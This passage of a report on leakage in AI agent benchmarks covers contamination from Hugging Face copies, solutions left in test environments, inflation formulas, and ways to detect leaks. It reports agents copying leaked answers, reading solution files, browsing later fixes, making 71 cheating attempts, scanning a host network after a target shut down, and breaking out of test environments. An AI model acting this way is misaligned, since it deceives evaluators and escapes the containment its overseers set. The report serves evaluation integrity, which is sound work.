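Users must request access to Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA on Hugging Face, but the agents found the answers in open copies that other people had uploaded. Some of those copies lacked the canary string, a unique marker that helps developers keep a dataset out of training data. In one transcript, an agent worked out its own answer, saw a different one in the dataset and submitted that.

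On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro scored over 10 points higher on contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research about 20 points higher. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. On GPQA, the agents did no better on contaminated questions than on others, but blocking the site still lowered Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on them, an effect the first comparison had missed.

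Blocking Hugging Face had only a modest effect on overall benchmark scores because so few questions were affected. A 15-point drop on 3.4% of the questions would lower the total by about half a point.

Han and colleagues also limited the search to pages that were online before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell but stayed well above the scores without search. Later pages may have included copies of questions in papers and discussions, but they could also have contained new and legitimate information. The date filter was also imperfect because it relied on dates that some pages don't provide.

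Search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. Han and colleagues suspect that these companies' tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. The agents could still have been contaminated, as a later experiment on one of Google's agents shows.

Wang and colleagues gave Gemini Deep Research 100 questions from MedQA, which come from US medical licensing exams. For 60 of them, it opened a page containing both the question and the answer. Medical exam questions circulate widely on flashcard sites, forums and exam-preparation pages, and a check limited to Hugging Face would miss these copies. But the leaks can't have added much to Gemini's score, because it got 99% with web search and 97% without.

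Two other commercial agents found fewer leaked answers to the same questions. Step Deep Research found answers to 9% of them, possibly because its search engine favours Chinese pages. Valyu, which appears to search selected professional sources, found none. But a specialised search engine is safe only if the test questions come from sources it doesn't search. When Wang and colleagues gave Valyu 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark built from medical abstracts that Valyu can search, it found answers to 65 of them according to the paper's appendix, or 78% according to the main text.

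In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent, on six medical and scientific benchmarks. They could inspect every search and page visit, and they recorded the three kinds of leak described earlier: links to benchmark material, the question or its source, and the answer itself.

The agent found explicit answers to 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from Indian medical entrance exams and have been public since 2022. The figure was about 8% for the medical part of MMLU, an older general-knowledge test, and between 1% and 3% for the other four benchmarks.

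Finding a leaked answer usually changed the agent's response at once. On MedQA, the agent had the right answer in 8% of cases just before it found a leaked one and in 90% just after. The 8% figure overstates the change because Wang and colleagues count an agent that hasn't yet proposed an answer as wrong. Sometimes a leaked answer misled the agent because the website listed the options in a different order from the test, but the agent often corrected itself a turn or two later.

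On four of the five benchmarks with enough data for this comparison, an agent that had already found the question's text was also 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to find the answer at any later turn. The result for the fifth, a set of 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, was too uncertain to interpret.

The paper's main result is that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on those 149 questions. The 4% figure seems to come from comparing the agent's score on all 149, 24.8%, with its score on the questions for which no benchmark-related links appeared, 20.8%. But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149, which could have added at most two points. The rest of the gap may be due to differences between the questions that produced such links and those that didn't. On two other benchmarks, the agent did worse when such links appeared.

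MedMCQA gives a better estimate of the effect of leaked answers because the agent found about 500 of them. It scored 87.3% overall and about 85% without the questions whose answers had leaked. This comparison also assumes that the questions with and without leaked answers are equally hard, which Wang and colleagues could not check.

### Answers left in the test environment

An agent can also find an answer without going online. CAISI discovered that someone had accidentally left a Cybench solution string in a task's configuration file. Some agents read the file, although it wasn't part of the challenge.

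SWE-bench Verified has a similar weakness, because each task comes with a copy of the software's code repository, including its history. Unless the evaluator trims that history, it can include changes made after the bug was reported. CAISI found that Claude Opus 4 had looked through some of these later changes. It never opened the fix for the bug it was assigned, but in one case it found a change to the tests for that bug, which could have shown it how the repaired code should behave.

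Exposed flags were far more common than lookups in Milner and colleagues' experiment. In 151 cases, about one in seven of the recovered flags, the agent got the flag from the test environment without carrying out an attack. All six models did this on a challenge called "robust_cbc".

In some of these cases, the test is working as intended. Printing all the readable text in a program is a standard first step in reverse engineering, and on a beginner's challenge the flag may be in that text on purpose. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that on very easy challenges even a human reviewer can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut.

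On Cybench, 31.0% of recovered flags had neither an attack nor a verified chain of reasoning behind them, compared with 8.6% on CTFTiny, a benchmark from an overlapping group of researchers. Both figures include the few flags that came from memory or the web. Easy challenges don't explain the Cybench result, because its tasks come from professional-level competitions. Agents also recovered fewer flags on Cybench than on the other benchmarks, so a few exposed flags change the percentage more.

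Whether a flag is exposed also depends on what the agent does. Only five challenges exposed their flags to all six models. In many other challenges, some models attacked the target while others came across the flag in a file or in command output. A benchmark builder who checks a challenge with one agent could therefore miss a flag that another agent will find.

The test environment can also fail to contain the agent. In one DeepRed run, the target machine shut down but the agent kept working on the host computer, where it scanned the local network and probed other systems until the researchers stopped it. In the more serious July 2026 incident described earlier, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their environment.

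## How much leakage adds to a score

An agent that finds the answers to 5% of its tasks usually gains less than 5 points. It would have solved some of those tasks anyway, and it may fail others even with the answer.

### The basic formula

Let c be the share of tasks on which leaked help reaches the agent, p the share of tasks the agent solves without such help, and q the share of leaked tasks it solves with it. The agent solves the remaining tasks, a share of 1 − c, at its usual rate p. Its score is then

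observed score = (1 − c)p + cq = p + c(q − p)

An agent that solves 20% of tasks unaided, gets leaked help on 10% of tasks and solves 90% of those will score 0.20 + 0.10 × (0.90 − 0.20) = 27%. The second term, 7 percentage points, is the inflation. A writeup in the knowledge base counts towards c, the share of tasks with leaked help, only if a search returns it.

Weaker agents gain more from the same leak. If leaks guarantee that an agent solves 10% of tasks, a true score of 20% rises to 28%, while a true score of 80% rises only to 82%. The ranking stays the same as long as both agents find the same number of leaks. An agent that searches harder can overtake a better one. For example, if it finds leaks on 15% of tasks, its score rises from 45% to 53%, which is higher than that of an agent that scores 50% without leaks.

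The formula assumes that, without the leak, the agent would solve the leaked tasks at the same rate as the rest. If the leaked tasks are easier or harder than the rest, the inflation is c(q − p_L), where p_L is the agent's solve rate on the leaked tasks without the leak. In the first example, the inflation would be 9 points if the agent would have failed all the leaked tasks without the leak, and 1 point if it would have solved 80% of them. Measuring leakage is difficult mainly because p_L is unknown.

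On Humanity's Last Exam, Han and colleagues found leaks on about 3.4% of questions, and Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 points higher on those than on the rest. This works out to about 0.7 points on the whole benchmark (0.034 × 20). The same calculation gives 0.3 points for Sonar Pro, which had a gap of about 10 points. On SimpleQA, where leaks affected about 1% of questions and Sonar Pro's gap was around 7 points, it gives less than 0.1 points. Han and colleagues argue that even small amounts matter on a hard benchmark, where a single point can change the ranking. However, 0.7 points wouldn't reverse the ranking in their example, where OpenAI's o3 leads o4-mini by 2.2 points.

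The formula can also be used to estimate c, the share of contaminated runs, from the scores with and without those runs. When OpenAI removed contaminated runs from its test of deep research, the score on collegiate challenges fell from 56.8% to 39.0%. If every contaminated run had succeeded, then c = (56.8 − 39.0) / (100 − 39.0), or about 29% of runs. The same calculation gives about 9% for the high-school challenges and 14% for the professional ones. If some contaminated runs failed, the true shares were higher.

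### How few leaks would produce CRAKEN's gain

The best version of CRAKEN, with graph retrieval, raised the solve rate on NYU CTF Bench from 19% to 22%, a net gain of six tasks out of 200. If leakage guarantees a solve, each randomly leaked task adds 1 − 0.19 = 0.81 solves on average, since the agent would have solved 19% of such tasks anyway. Seven or eight leaked tasks (6 / 0.81 ≈ 7.4) would therefore produce the whole gain. If each of those tasks had one writeup in the store, the leaked writeups would be about one in 170 of the 1,298 stored there.

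However, a leaked writeup doesn't guarantee a solve. In the CTF-Dojo experiments by Zhuo and colleagues, a matching writeup without the flag led to extra solves on about a third of challenges. At that rate, it would take about 18 leaked tasks to produce CRAKEN's gain. The table gives both figures for the retrieval gains described earlier.

| Result | Rate without retrieval | Net extra solves | Leaks needed if each ensures a solve | Leaks needed if each adds a third of a solve |
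|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAKEN, default | 19% of 200 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| CRAKEN, graph retrieval | 19% of 200 | 6 | 7–8 | 18 |
| CTFAgent on NYU CTF Bench | 6.5% of 200 | 5 | 5–6 | 15 |
| CTFAgent on InterCode-CTF | 59% of 100 | 14 | 34 | 42 |

These figures show that the gains are fragile, but they are not evidence that benchmark answers leaked to CRAKEN through retrieval. Shao and colleagues left out every CSAW writeup, and the one retrieval they print in full draws on challenges from other competitions.

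CTFAgent's gain on InterCode-CTF is harder to explain by random leaks, because the agent solved most tasks without retrieval and a random leak would often be for a task it could already solve. If the leaks fell only on tasks it would otherwise have failed, 14 would be enough to produce the gain. Leakage could still explain the gain if it took more than 14 leaks, because popular practice challenges have many published solutions and Ji and colleagues state no rule for excluding them.

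### Chance, and why to compare task by task

Even with no leaks, a gain of six tasks could be luck. The standard error of a solve rate p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly how far the score would typically move if the team drew another n tasks of the same kind. For a solve rate of 22% on 200 tasks, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, about the size of CRAKEN's gain. The standard error of the difference between two such scores from separate sets of tasks is about 4 points.

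CRAKEN and D-CIPHER attempted the same 200 tasks, though, so it is better to compare them one task at a time. Both the default CRAKEN and D-CIPHER solved 33 tasks, and both failed 153. Those 186 tasks reveal nothing about which system is better, but the differences in difficulty among them make up most of the 4-point error. Only the other 14 matter, of which CRAKEN gained nine and lost five. With g gains and l losses, the standard error of the paired difference is

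√(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n = √(14 − 16/200) / 200 ≈ 1.9 points

Pairing therefore halves the uncertainty, but the default version's 2-point gain could still easily be due to chance, as the earlier coin-toss calculation for the nine-to-five split showed. CRAKEN would have needed to win at least 12 of the 14 disagreements for a result that luck alone would produce less than 5% of the time.

The graph version's lead over D-CIPHER isn't statistically significant either. It solved one fewer reverse-engineering task, so it must have lost at least one task and gained at least seven. A split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Its 22% score is also the highest of six CRAKEN configurations that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout, so some of the lead probably comes from choosing the best configuration after seeing the results.

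The coin-toss method is called an exact McNemar test. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents whose memory holds outdated facts, uses it to compare retrieval settings on the same questions. The paper also warns that all its questions draw on a single history, so the results may not carry over to other benchmarks. Results on NYU CTF Bench call for similar caution because all its tasks come from one family of competitions.

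### What 71 cheating attempts can explain

In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, web search raised the number of solved model-task pairs from 68 to 130 out of 540. The gain of 62 is too large to attribute to chance. It is close to the 71 cheating attempts in the logs, but that similarity alone doesn't show that cheating caused the gain.

Subtracting the 71 attempts to cheat from the 130 solves doesn't give the number of honest solves. Each model had up to three tries at a task, so several attempts to cheat can belong to one model-task pair. An attempt can also fail, or succeed on a task the agent would have solved anyway. The subtraction would leave 59 honest solves, nine fewer than the agent managed without search, which would mean that search made it worse at hacking.

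If all 71 attempts fell on different pairs, all succeeded, and the tasks were otherwise typical, the agent would have solved 12.6% of them without help. By the formula, cheating would then add 71 × (1 − 0.126) ≈ 62 solves, which equals the observed gain. This match is only weak evidence that cheating explains the whole gain, because the first two assumptions maximise the estimate. If only half the attempts produced separate solves, cheating would account for 31, and the other 31 would have to come from legitimate research, the revised prompt or undetected cheating.

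To measure how much leakage adds to a score, one would need to list the pairs in which the agent solved the task with a leaked solution, then rerun those pairs without access to the solutions.

### Comparing leaked tasks with clean ones

The cheapest estimate of the leak's effect compares the agent's solve rate on leaked tasks with its rate on clean ones. With p_C for the rate on clean tasks, that gap has two parts:

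q − p_C = (q − p_L) + (p_L − p_C)

The first part is the effect of the leak. The second is the difference in difficulty, and it can be larger than the first.

*AICrypto* (2025), a test of cryptography skills, shows how misleading it can be to estimate leakage by comparing challenges with and without public solutions. Official solutions were online for 85 of its 150 CTF challenges. Based on the counts of solved challenges, all 17 models did worse on those 85 than on the other 65. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 47% of the challenges with official solutions and 68% of those without. *AICrypto* concludes from this that contamination did not meaningfully inflate scores.

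A published solution can hardly make a model 21 points worse, so the challenges with organisers' solutions and those without must differ in difficulty, perhaps because organisers are more likely to write up hard challenges. If the challenges with organisers' solutions are much harder, leakage could have raised their scores considerably and still left them below the others. Leakage may also have affected the challenges without organisers' solutions, since players may have published their own.

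Wang and colleagues had the same problem on MedQA. Their agent scored 88.0% on questions where its search results included benchmark-related links and 92.8% on questions where they didn't, although it got nearly every question right once it had found the actual answer. The score with links may be lower because harder questions lead to more searching, which turns up more of these links.

They also looked at timing. They used a Cox model, a tool from medical statistics for studying how long patients survive, to estimate the chance h(t) that an agent reaches its first correct answer at turn t:

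h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + β₃x₃(t))

Here h₀ is the chance with no leak, and each x changes from 0 to 1 once the agent has come across one kind of leak: a link, the question's text or the answer. Finding the answer multiplied the chance by 2.2 to 8.9, depending on the benchmark. The 8.9 figure, for questions from Humanity's Last Exam, is based on five leaks, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 32.

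This is good evidence that agents use leaked answers when they find them, but it doesn't measure how much those answers raise scores. An agent may reach the right answer sooner without getting more questions right by the end. The model also compares different questions at the same turn, so it only partly controls for differences in difficulty.

### Blocking a source and rerunning

Rerunning the leaked questions with the source blocked allows a direct estimate of p_L, because the questions stay the same. The drop of about 15 points that Han and colleagues measured after blocking Hugging Face is the most convincing estimate so far of how much leaked answers add.

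The drop in score on the rerun can still understate the leak, because an agent may find the same answer on another site. This would be a serious problem with CTF challenges, whose solutions often exist on several blogs and code repositories. Blocking a whole site can also remove legitimate material, in which case the drop overstates the leak. Running some clean questions with the same block would show how much the block itself lowers the score, although those questions might depend on the site less.

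The estimate covers only the leaks that the evaluators noticed. If a question's answer leaked through a forum post that nobody flagged, the question stays in the clean group and raises that group's score.

### Turning retrieval off

Turning retrieval off removes legitimate help along with leaked answers. Han and colleagues report that search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on Humanity's Last Exam. Known leaks from Hugging Face added less than a point, so attributing the whole gain to contamination would greatly overestimate its effect, unless other sites leaked far more.

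MedMCQA, the Indian medical exam questions, allows a rough split. The agent that Wang and colleagues tested scored 72.5% without search and 87.3% with it. It found leaked answers to 24% of the questions and got about 95% of those right. The inflation depends on what the agent would have done without the leaks:

- If it would have scored 72.5% on those questions, its rate with no search at all, the leaks added 0.24 × (95 − 72.5), or about 5.4 points.
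- If it would have scored 85%, its rate with search on the questions that didn't leak, they added about 2.4 points.

The lower figure is the better estimate if the test is meant to allow search, because an agent that missed the leaked answer could still have searched the rest of the web. By either estimate, leaks account for less than half of the 15-point gain. Both figures assume that the leaked questions are of typical difficulty.

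The CTFAgent ablation has the same limitation. It removed the whole knowledge base, so it measures the total effect of retrieval and can't separate the effect of any leaks from the rest. Ji and colleagues ran each task once with the model's randomness setting at zero. This reduces variation between runs, but a single run can't show how much remains.

*A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes a more careful way to switch retrieval off. Its agent diagnoses and repairs faults in Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines. In the control group, the system still performs the search, but a filter drops every result before it reaches the agent. This is a better control than feeding the agent irrelevant text, which can itself change what a model does. The design includes 20 runs per group in each of three scenarios and a decision rule for interpreting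 each outcome, with a plan to invest elsewhere if retrieval had no effect. CTF evaluations would also benefit from repeated runs and a decision rule.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

Lee and colleagues also tried to measure contamination by changing the prompt while keeping the tools, budget and tasks the same. They told D-CIPHER not to use any "pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment" and to rely on its own reasoning. The agent had no web search tool. They tested two models because Anthropic had retired the third, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

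GPT-4.1 went from 26 solves to 17, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 23 to 18. Their combined total fell from 49 to 35 out of 360 (13.6% to 9.7%). Lee and colleagues conclude that a significant part of D-CIPHER's success probably came from recalling or reconstructing known solutions.

The instruction could easily have suppressed more than recalled answers. A model's knowledge of buffer overflows and RC4 is pre-trained, and so is its ability to write Python. The team meant to leave normal security knowledge available but didn't say so in the instruction, and a model that took it literally would do worse on any challenge, including a brand-new one. However, some recall probably continued despite the instruction, because a model can't reliably tell whether an idea came from memory or from reasoning.

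The 3.9-point drop is only about 1.6 standard errors if we treat the two versions as separate samples. A paired comparison could make the drop more convincing if the two versions' results differed on no more than about 40 pairs.

A simple control would be to give the same instruction to an agent working on challenges newer than its training data, where it has nothing to recall. If the score also dropped there, that drop would be due to the instruction itself, and only the additional drop on older challenges would suggest contamination.

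### Old challenges against live ones

Nobody can look up the solution to a challenge before anyone has published one. Lee and colleagues therefore ran their agents in five competitions while these were still going on, in July and August 2025. They used D-CIPHER and EnIGMA, an earlier agent with interactive tools for debugging. Averaged over all the combinations, the agents solved 14.4% of tasks on NYU CTF Bench and 6.3% in the live competitions. The percentages correspond to these counts:

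| Model and agent | NYU CTF Bench (of 180) | Live competitions (of 176) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, EnIGMA | 35 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1, D-CIPHER | 26 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, EnIGMA | 31 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, D-CIPHER | 23 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EnIGMA | 22 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER | 19 | 9 |

The 8-point difference cannot simply be attributed to leakage, because the live challenges may have been harder. Lee and colleagues checked this with the weights that CTFtime assigns to competitions, which reflect who takes part, how they place and how the community votes. The average weight was 39.6 for the live events and 31.6 for the competitions in the benchmark, so the live events were somewhat harder by this measure. But a weight describes a whole competition, and a prestigious event can include easy puzzles. The team calls its analysis suggestive.

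The part of the gap that difficulty doesn't explain is probably mostly due to training contamination. Neither agent had a search tool in this comparison, but the benchmark's challenges date from 2017 to 2023, and all three models trained on data from 2024 or later. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how much retrieval inflates a score.

The models ranked in the same order in both settings, with GPT-4.1 first, Gemini second and Claude third. The formula would lead us to expect this if all three had similar exposure to leaks, and the result suggests that an inflated benchmark can still be useful for comparing models. But the evidence is thin, because the live totals across both agents are 26, 22 and 18 solves, so each model leads the next by only four. With D-CIPHER alone, the order changes, and Gemini leads by one solve.

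### Two stores that differ only in the leak

For a fixed knowledge base, a better experiment is possible. An evaluator would run the same agent on the same tasks with two stores that are identical except that one contains writeups of the test tasks. The difference between the two scores is then the effect of the leak. A third run with no retrieval would show what the clean store is worth:

value of legitimate retrieval = clean store − no retrieval

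inflation from leakage = leaky store − clean store

If a hypothetical agent scores 20% without retrieval, 23% with the clean store and 40% with the leaky one, legitimate help adds 3 points and leaks add 17. An ordinary ablation, which compares the leaky store only with no retrieval, would show a single gain of 20 points.

An evaluator can measure how much leakage adds to a score by splitting the test tasks at random into two halves and building two document stores, each containing the writeups for one half. The agent attempts every task once with each store, so it has access to the task's writeup in only one of the two attempts. Comparing attempts at the same task controls for difficulty. The two stores are also about the same size, whereas deleting all the test tasks' writeups from one store would make it smaller and cause other documents to be retrieved in their place.

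The transcripts would also show how often the retriever delivered the right writeup, which gives c in the formula, and how often the agent then succeeded, which gives q. Repeating the experiment with the flags removed from the writeups would show how often the agent succeeded by copying a flag rather than by following the writeup's method.

With the $3 cap per task that Shao and colleagues set for CRAKEN, testing 200 tasks under three store conditions (leaky, clean and none) with three repeats would take 1,800 runs and cost at most about $5,400. The effect should be easy to detect. If the retriever found the writeup for 80% of tasks and each writeup raised the chance of a solve by about 33 percentage points, the leaky store would produce about 50 extra solves, far more than the 14 disagreements between CRAKEN and D-CIPHER.

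No published study of a security agent appears to have measured how much leakage through retrieval adds to its score. The closest is CTF-Dojo, in which Zhuo and colleagues ran the same models on the same challenges with and without writeups of those challenges. With the writeups, the models solved 29% more challenges on average, and up to 64% more for one model. But the experiment didn't use a retriever. It also didn't test the models with writeups of other challenges, which would have shown how much of the gain came from having any good worked example to read.

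In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran a closely matched experiment on training contamination. They trained small language models from scratch on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition mathematics problems, with a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies. Up to about ten copies made little difference to the number of problems solved, but scores jumped at around 100 copies.

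When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the gains disappeared, so the models had memorised the text without learning any mathematics. Those models had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost no MATH problems without having seen them in training, which makes the result less surprising. A capable agent with a writeup in its prompt can adapt the method to new numbers, as the CTF-Dojo models did when the flags were missing.

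The study is still a useful template because it varied the amount of contamination. A store experiment could do the same by including writeups for 5%, 20% and 50% of the test tasks. If leaked writeups help only on their own tasks, the score should rise in a straight line, as the formula implies. If it rises faster at first and then levels off, the writeups probably also contain techniques that help on other tasks, and some of the apparent leakage is legitimate help.

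## How to detect leakage before and after a run

An evaluator can audit a fixed knowledge base for leaks before a run, but can find leaks from the open web only by checking the transcripts afterwards. Transcripts are worth checking for a fixed knowledge base too, because every audit method misses some leaks.

### Searching for exact matches

To audit the knowledge base, the builder needs its full text and everything known about the test tasks, including their descriptions, files, flags and official solutions. It makes sense to start with exact searches, which take little effort, and leave human reading for last.

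A text search for every flag in the benchmark takes seconds and rarely gives a false alarm, because flags are unusual strings. It finds copies of the benchmark and writeups that print the flag as plain text, but misses writeups that black out the flag, show it in a screenshot or leave it encoded. For example, "flag{" becomes "ZmxhZ3s=" in base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits. The builder should search whole documents, because splitting them into chunks can cut a flag in two.

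Searching for the names of challenges and competitions also finds writeups that leave out the flag. It gives more false alarms, since many challenges are named with ordinary words. One Cybench challenge is called "avatar", so a match on that word is weak evidence unless the competition's name appears nearby. The search will miss translated titles and challenges reused under a new name.

For tests built on real software flaws, the builder can search for CVE numbers and commit hashes, which are far more distinctive than names. This search misses the unnumbered advisories and copied fixes described earlier.

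A file hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash whatever their names, so comparing hashes finds a challenge that somebody has republished under another title. In one of the Cybench runs that Kouremetis and colleagues examined, Claude Opus 4.8 downloaded the organisers' writeups and compared hashes to confirm that it had the right challenge. Comparing hashes fails if somebody has recompiled the program or replaced its flag, because changing a single byte changes the hash.

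### Overlapping word sequences

To find copied passages that contain no telltale name, a program can compare short runs of words, called n-grams. If Gₙ(x) is the set of all sequences of n consecutive words in a text x, the overlap between a test task t and a document d is

overlap(t, d) = |Gₙ(t) ∩ Gₙ(d)| / |Gₙ(t)|

The numerator counts the sequences that occur in both texts, and the denominator counts those in the task. Dividing by the task's count keeps the other text in a long document from lowering the score of a copied passage.

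If n = 3 and the description of Night Ferry, the invented ticket challenge from earlier, includes "predict the next ticket number to win the flag", those nine words contain seven three-word sequences. A writeup with the sentence "you must predict the next ticket number to get the flag" shares four of them, so the overlap is 4/7, or 57%. The other three don't match because the writeup has "get" instead of "win". The paraphrase "guess which ticket comes next and the server reveals its secret" shares none of the seven.

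Longer sequences give fewer false alarms, because two authors rarely write the same 13 words by chance. Ovadia and colleagues used n = 13 to audit the training data for their security models and removed an example after a single match. They first lowercased the text and removed punctuation so that formatting differences wouldn't hide a copy. The whole audit removed about 3.8% of the candidate examples. Most of these came from text that a model had written from CVE records and similar catalogues, whose wording sometimes matches benchmark questions about the same entries. Some of the removed examples may not have revealed any answers. A team with millions of examples can discard them with little harm, but the builder of a store with 1,298 writeups may prefer to check each match by hand.

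Word overlap works poorly on distilled notes. The payload in the leaked Night Ferry note was `next = (17 * last + 43) % 101`. Without punctuation, it has only five words (next, 17, last, 43, 101), so it cannot match a 13-word sequence on its own. A search for the numbers 17, 43 and 101 close together would find it, but someone would have to choose the values to search for in every task.

### Nearest neighbours and human reading

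Embedding search can catch paraphrased copies of a task or its solution, and translated copies if the embedding model handles both languages. For each test task, the builder searches the knowledge base with the description, the source code and the official solution, and keeps the closest results. Using the agent's own retriever helps, because a leaked document does the most damage if that retriever ranks it first.

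Similarity alone can't distinguish a leaked answer from a useful writeup of another challenge that uses the same technique, because both will rank near the top. A person therefore has to read the closest pairs. The 200 tasks in NYU CTF Bench and CRAKEN's 1,298 writeups form 259,600 possible pairs, but taking only the five nearest writeups for each task leaves 1,000. The reader looks for details unique to the test task, such as its key, its constants or the address of a hidden function.

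A distilled note may not contain details that identify the challenge it came from. For example, "Recover the constants by subtracting consecutive outputs" could come from Night Ferry or a dozen other challenges, and reading the note more closely won't reveal which. A builder who distils writeups should therefore store the source's address with each note.

The table shows how the checks should perform against five versions of one writeup, the last four of which lack the challenge's name and flag. No published audit seems to have measured this for CTF writeups, so the entries are inferences from how each method works.

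| Check | Original | Name and flag removed | Also reworded | Also translated | Distilled note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags and names | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| File hashes | Attached files only | Attached files only | Attached files only | Attached files only | Missed |
| Word overlap | Found if it quotes the task | Found if it quotes the task | Mostly missed | Copied code only | Mostly missed |
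| Nearest neighbours | Found | Found | Usually found | Depends on the embedding model | Often found |
| Human reading of close pairs | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed | Needs a reader of the language | Only if specific details remain |

### Canary strings

Canary strings are long random markers that benchmark developers put in their files. They have no other use, so finding one in a dataset shows that benchmark material got in. Peng and colleagues note, for example, that the XBOW challenges include a canary from the Alignment Research Center. Developers use canaries mainly to check training data, but an evaluator can also search for them in a knowledge base or in the pages an agent opened.

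A canary can only expose leaks of files that contain it. Players who publish writeups have no reason to include the benchmark's canary, and many writeups are older than the benchmark. Copies of the benchmark can also lose the canary, as Han and colleagues saw on Hugging Face, and distilling a document into a note will usually remove it. So although finding a canary is strong evidence of leaked benchmark material, its absence is very weak evidence that nothing leaked.

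### Logging what the agent read

After a run, the evaluator needs a log of all the outside text that entered the agent's memory. It should include every search query, the results in order, and the full text of each page or passage, since a web page may change before anyone checks it. Logging only the search tool isn't enough if the agent also has a command line, because it can download pages with curl. In a system like CRAKEN, the log should include both the retrieved documents and the hint. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends adding the grader's input, rubric and decision.

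Han and colleagues logged every source their agents retrieved and checked the list with a short script. The script counts a question as contaminated if a source's address contains both "huggingface" and a name for the benchmark, such as "gpqa" or "simpleqa". It does not check the page's content. Han and colleagues acknowledge that it misses copies on other sites and copies with unexpected names.

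Keyword matching can also give false alarms. The check for Humanity's Last Exam searches for "hle", which also appears in "athlete", so it would flag a Hugging Face dataset about athletes as a leak. Han and colleagues recommend also searching the retrieved text for the exact wording of test questions, and having language models and people review the transcripts.

### Reviewing transcripts with language models

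Transcripts can run to hundreds of messages, so CAISI built a tool that uses language models to review them first. CAISI deliberately made the first version flag too much: it reported any internet search and any successful solution that differed from the expected one. People then read the reported cases and refined the rules. Starting with too many alerts is safer than starting with too few, because a person can dismiss a false alert but may never look at a case the tool missed.

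CAISI found several ways to make the reviewers more reliable or their work easier to check:

- It gave them the intended solution. Without it, they often mistook a normal solution for a shortcut, because CTF designers hide flags in so many ways.
- It told them whether the agent had succeeded, which they had trouble working out from the transcript.
- It wrote examples for each benchmark of what they should and shouldn't report.
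- It combined the verdicts of several models to reduce stray errors. Cases where the models disagreed also revealed unclear rules.
- It had them return message numbers, so that a person could go straight to the evidence.

Intended solutions help a reviewer, but an agent must not find them. CAISI suggests that benchmark developers could share them only on request.

Human confirmation removed false alerts from the counts that CAISI reported, but CAISI warns that "false negatives are still a possibility".

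CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* explains that several of these practices went into a joint guide with the UK's AISI and other evaluators. That guide, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), advises making reviewer models cite the lines they rely on, because the models sometimes report content that clearly isn't in the logs. It also suggests reading the logs of successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, and of runs by agents that solved hard tasks while failing easy ones.

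Models that review transcripts for cheating are especially likely to miss it in long ones. Kouremetis and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 review 1,518 Cybench runs by 22 models. When they read several hundred transcripts themselves, they found that the reviewer had missed signs of cheating in transcripts with more than 100 messages. They therefore added a program that searches for fixed patterns, such as competition names, the word "writeup" and commands that read flag files.

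The pattern search has the opposite fault of matching legitimate solutions. An agent that has broken into a server often finishes the challenge by sending the server a command to print the flag. The search can't reliably distinguish this from an agent reading a flag file on its own machine. Kouremetis and colleagues had the model reconsider such matches in context, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

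Neither CAISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues give an error rate for their reviewers, and results from other tasks vary. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of whether coding agents game their graders, GPT-5 as judge had one false positive on the unambiguous problems and no known false negatives. But these were contest programming problems, and others had less success with language-model judges, according to the paper. Dubois and colleagues' scanner for refusals to attempt a task agreed almost perfectly with human labels, but a refusal is much easier to recognise than a leaked hint. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which the best model judged the safety of agents' actions correctly only 74% of the time.

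A reviewer can appear to catch faults that it cannot detect. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes an experiment that planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. One judge model saw only the request and the final reply. It reported between 34% and 76% of the faults, depending on the type, even for four types that left the reply unchanged. For those four types, its input was identical to that of the correct run, so it was flagging correct runs at the same rate.

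The paper recommends subtracting the alert rate on the correct originals from the rate on the faulty copies. For this judge, the difference was zero. When the judge was given every step and instructed to check each one, the difference was 1.00, the highest possible value. An evaluator could test a leakage reviewer the same way by inserting retrieved writeups into copies of clean transcripts.

### Why a person has to confirm each alert

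Even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alerts when contamination is rare. Suppose a reviewer flags 90% of contaminated runs and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Given 10 contaminated runs and 1,000 clean ones, it would raise 9 correct alerts and 50 false ones.

| | Contaminated | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| No alert | 1 | 950 | 951 |
| Total | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |

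The reviewer is right about 95% of all runs, but only 9 of its 59 alerts, or 15%, are correct. A team that accepted every alert would report a contamination rate of 5.8% when the true rate is 1.0%, and it might throw out 50 clean runs. Reading the 59 transcripts would prevent both mistakes and take far less work than reading all 1,010.

The same reviewer would do much better where contamination is common. With a contaminated share c, a detection rate r and a false-positive rate f, the share of alerts that are correct is

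cr / (cr + (1 − c)f)

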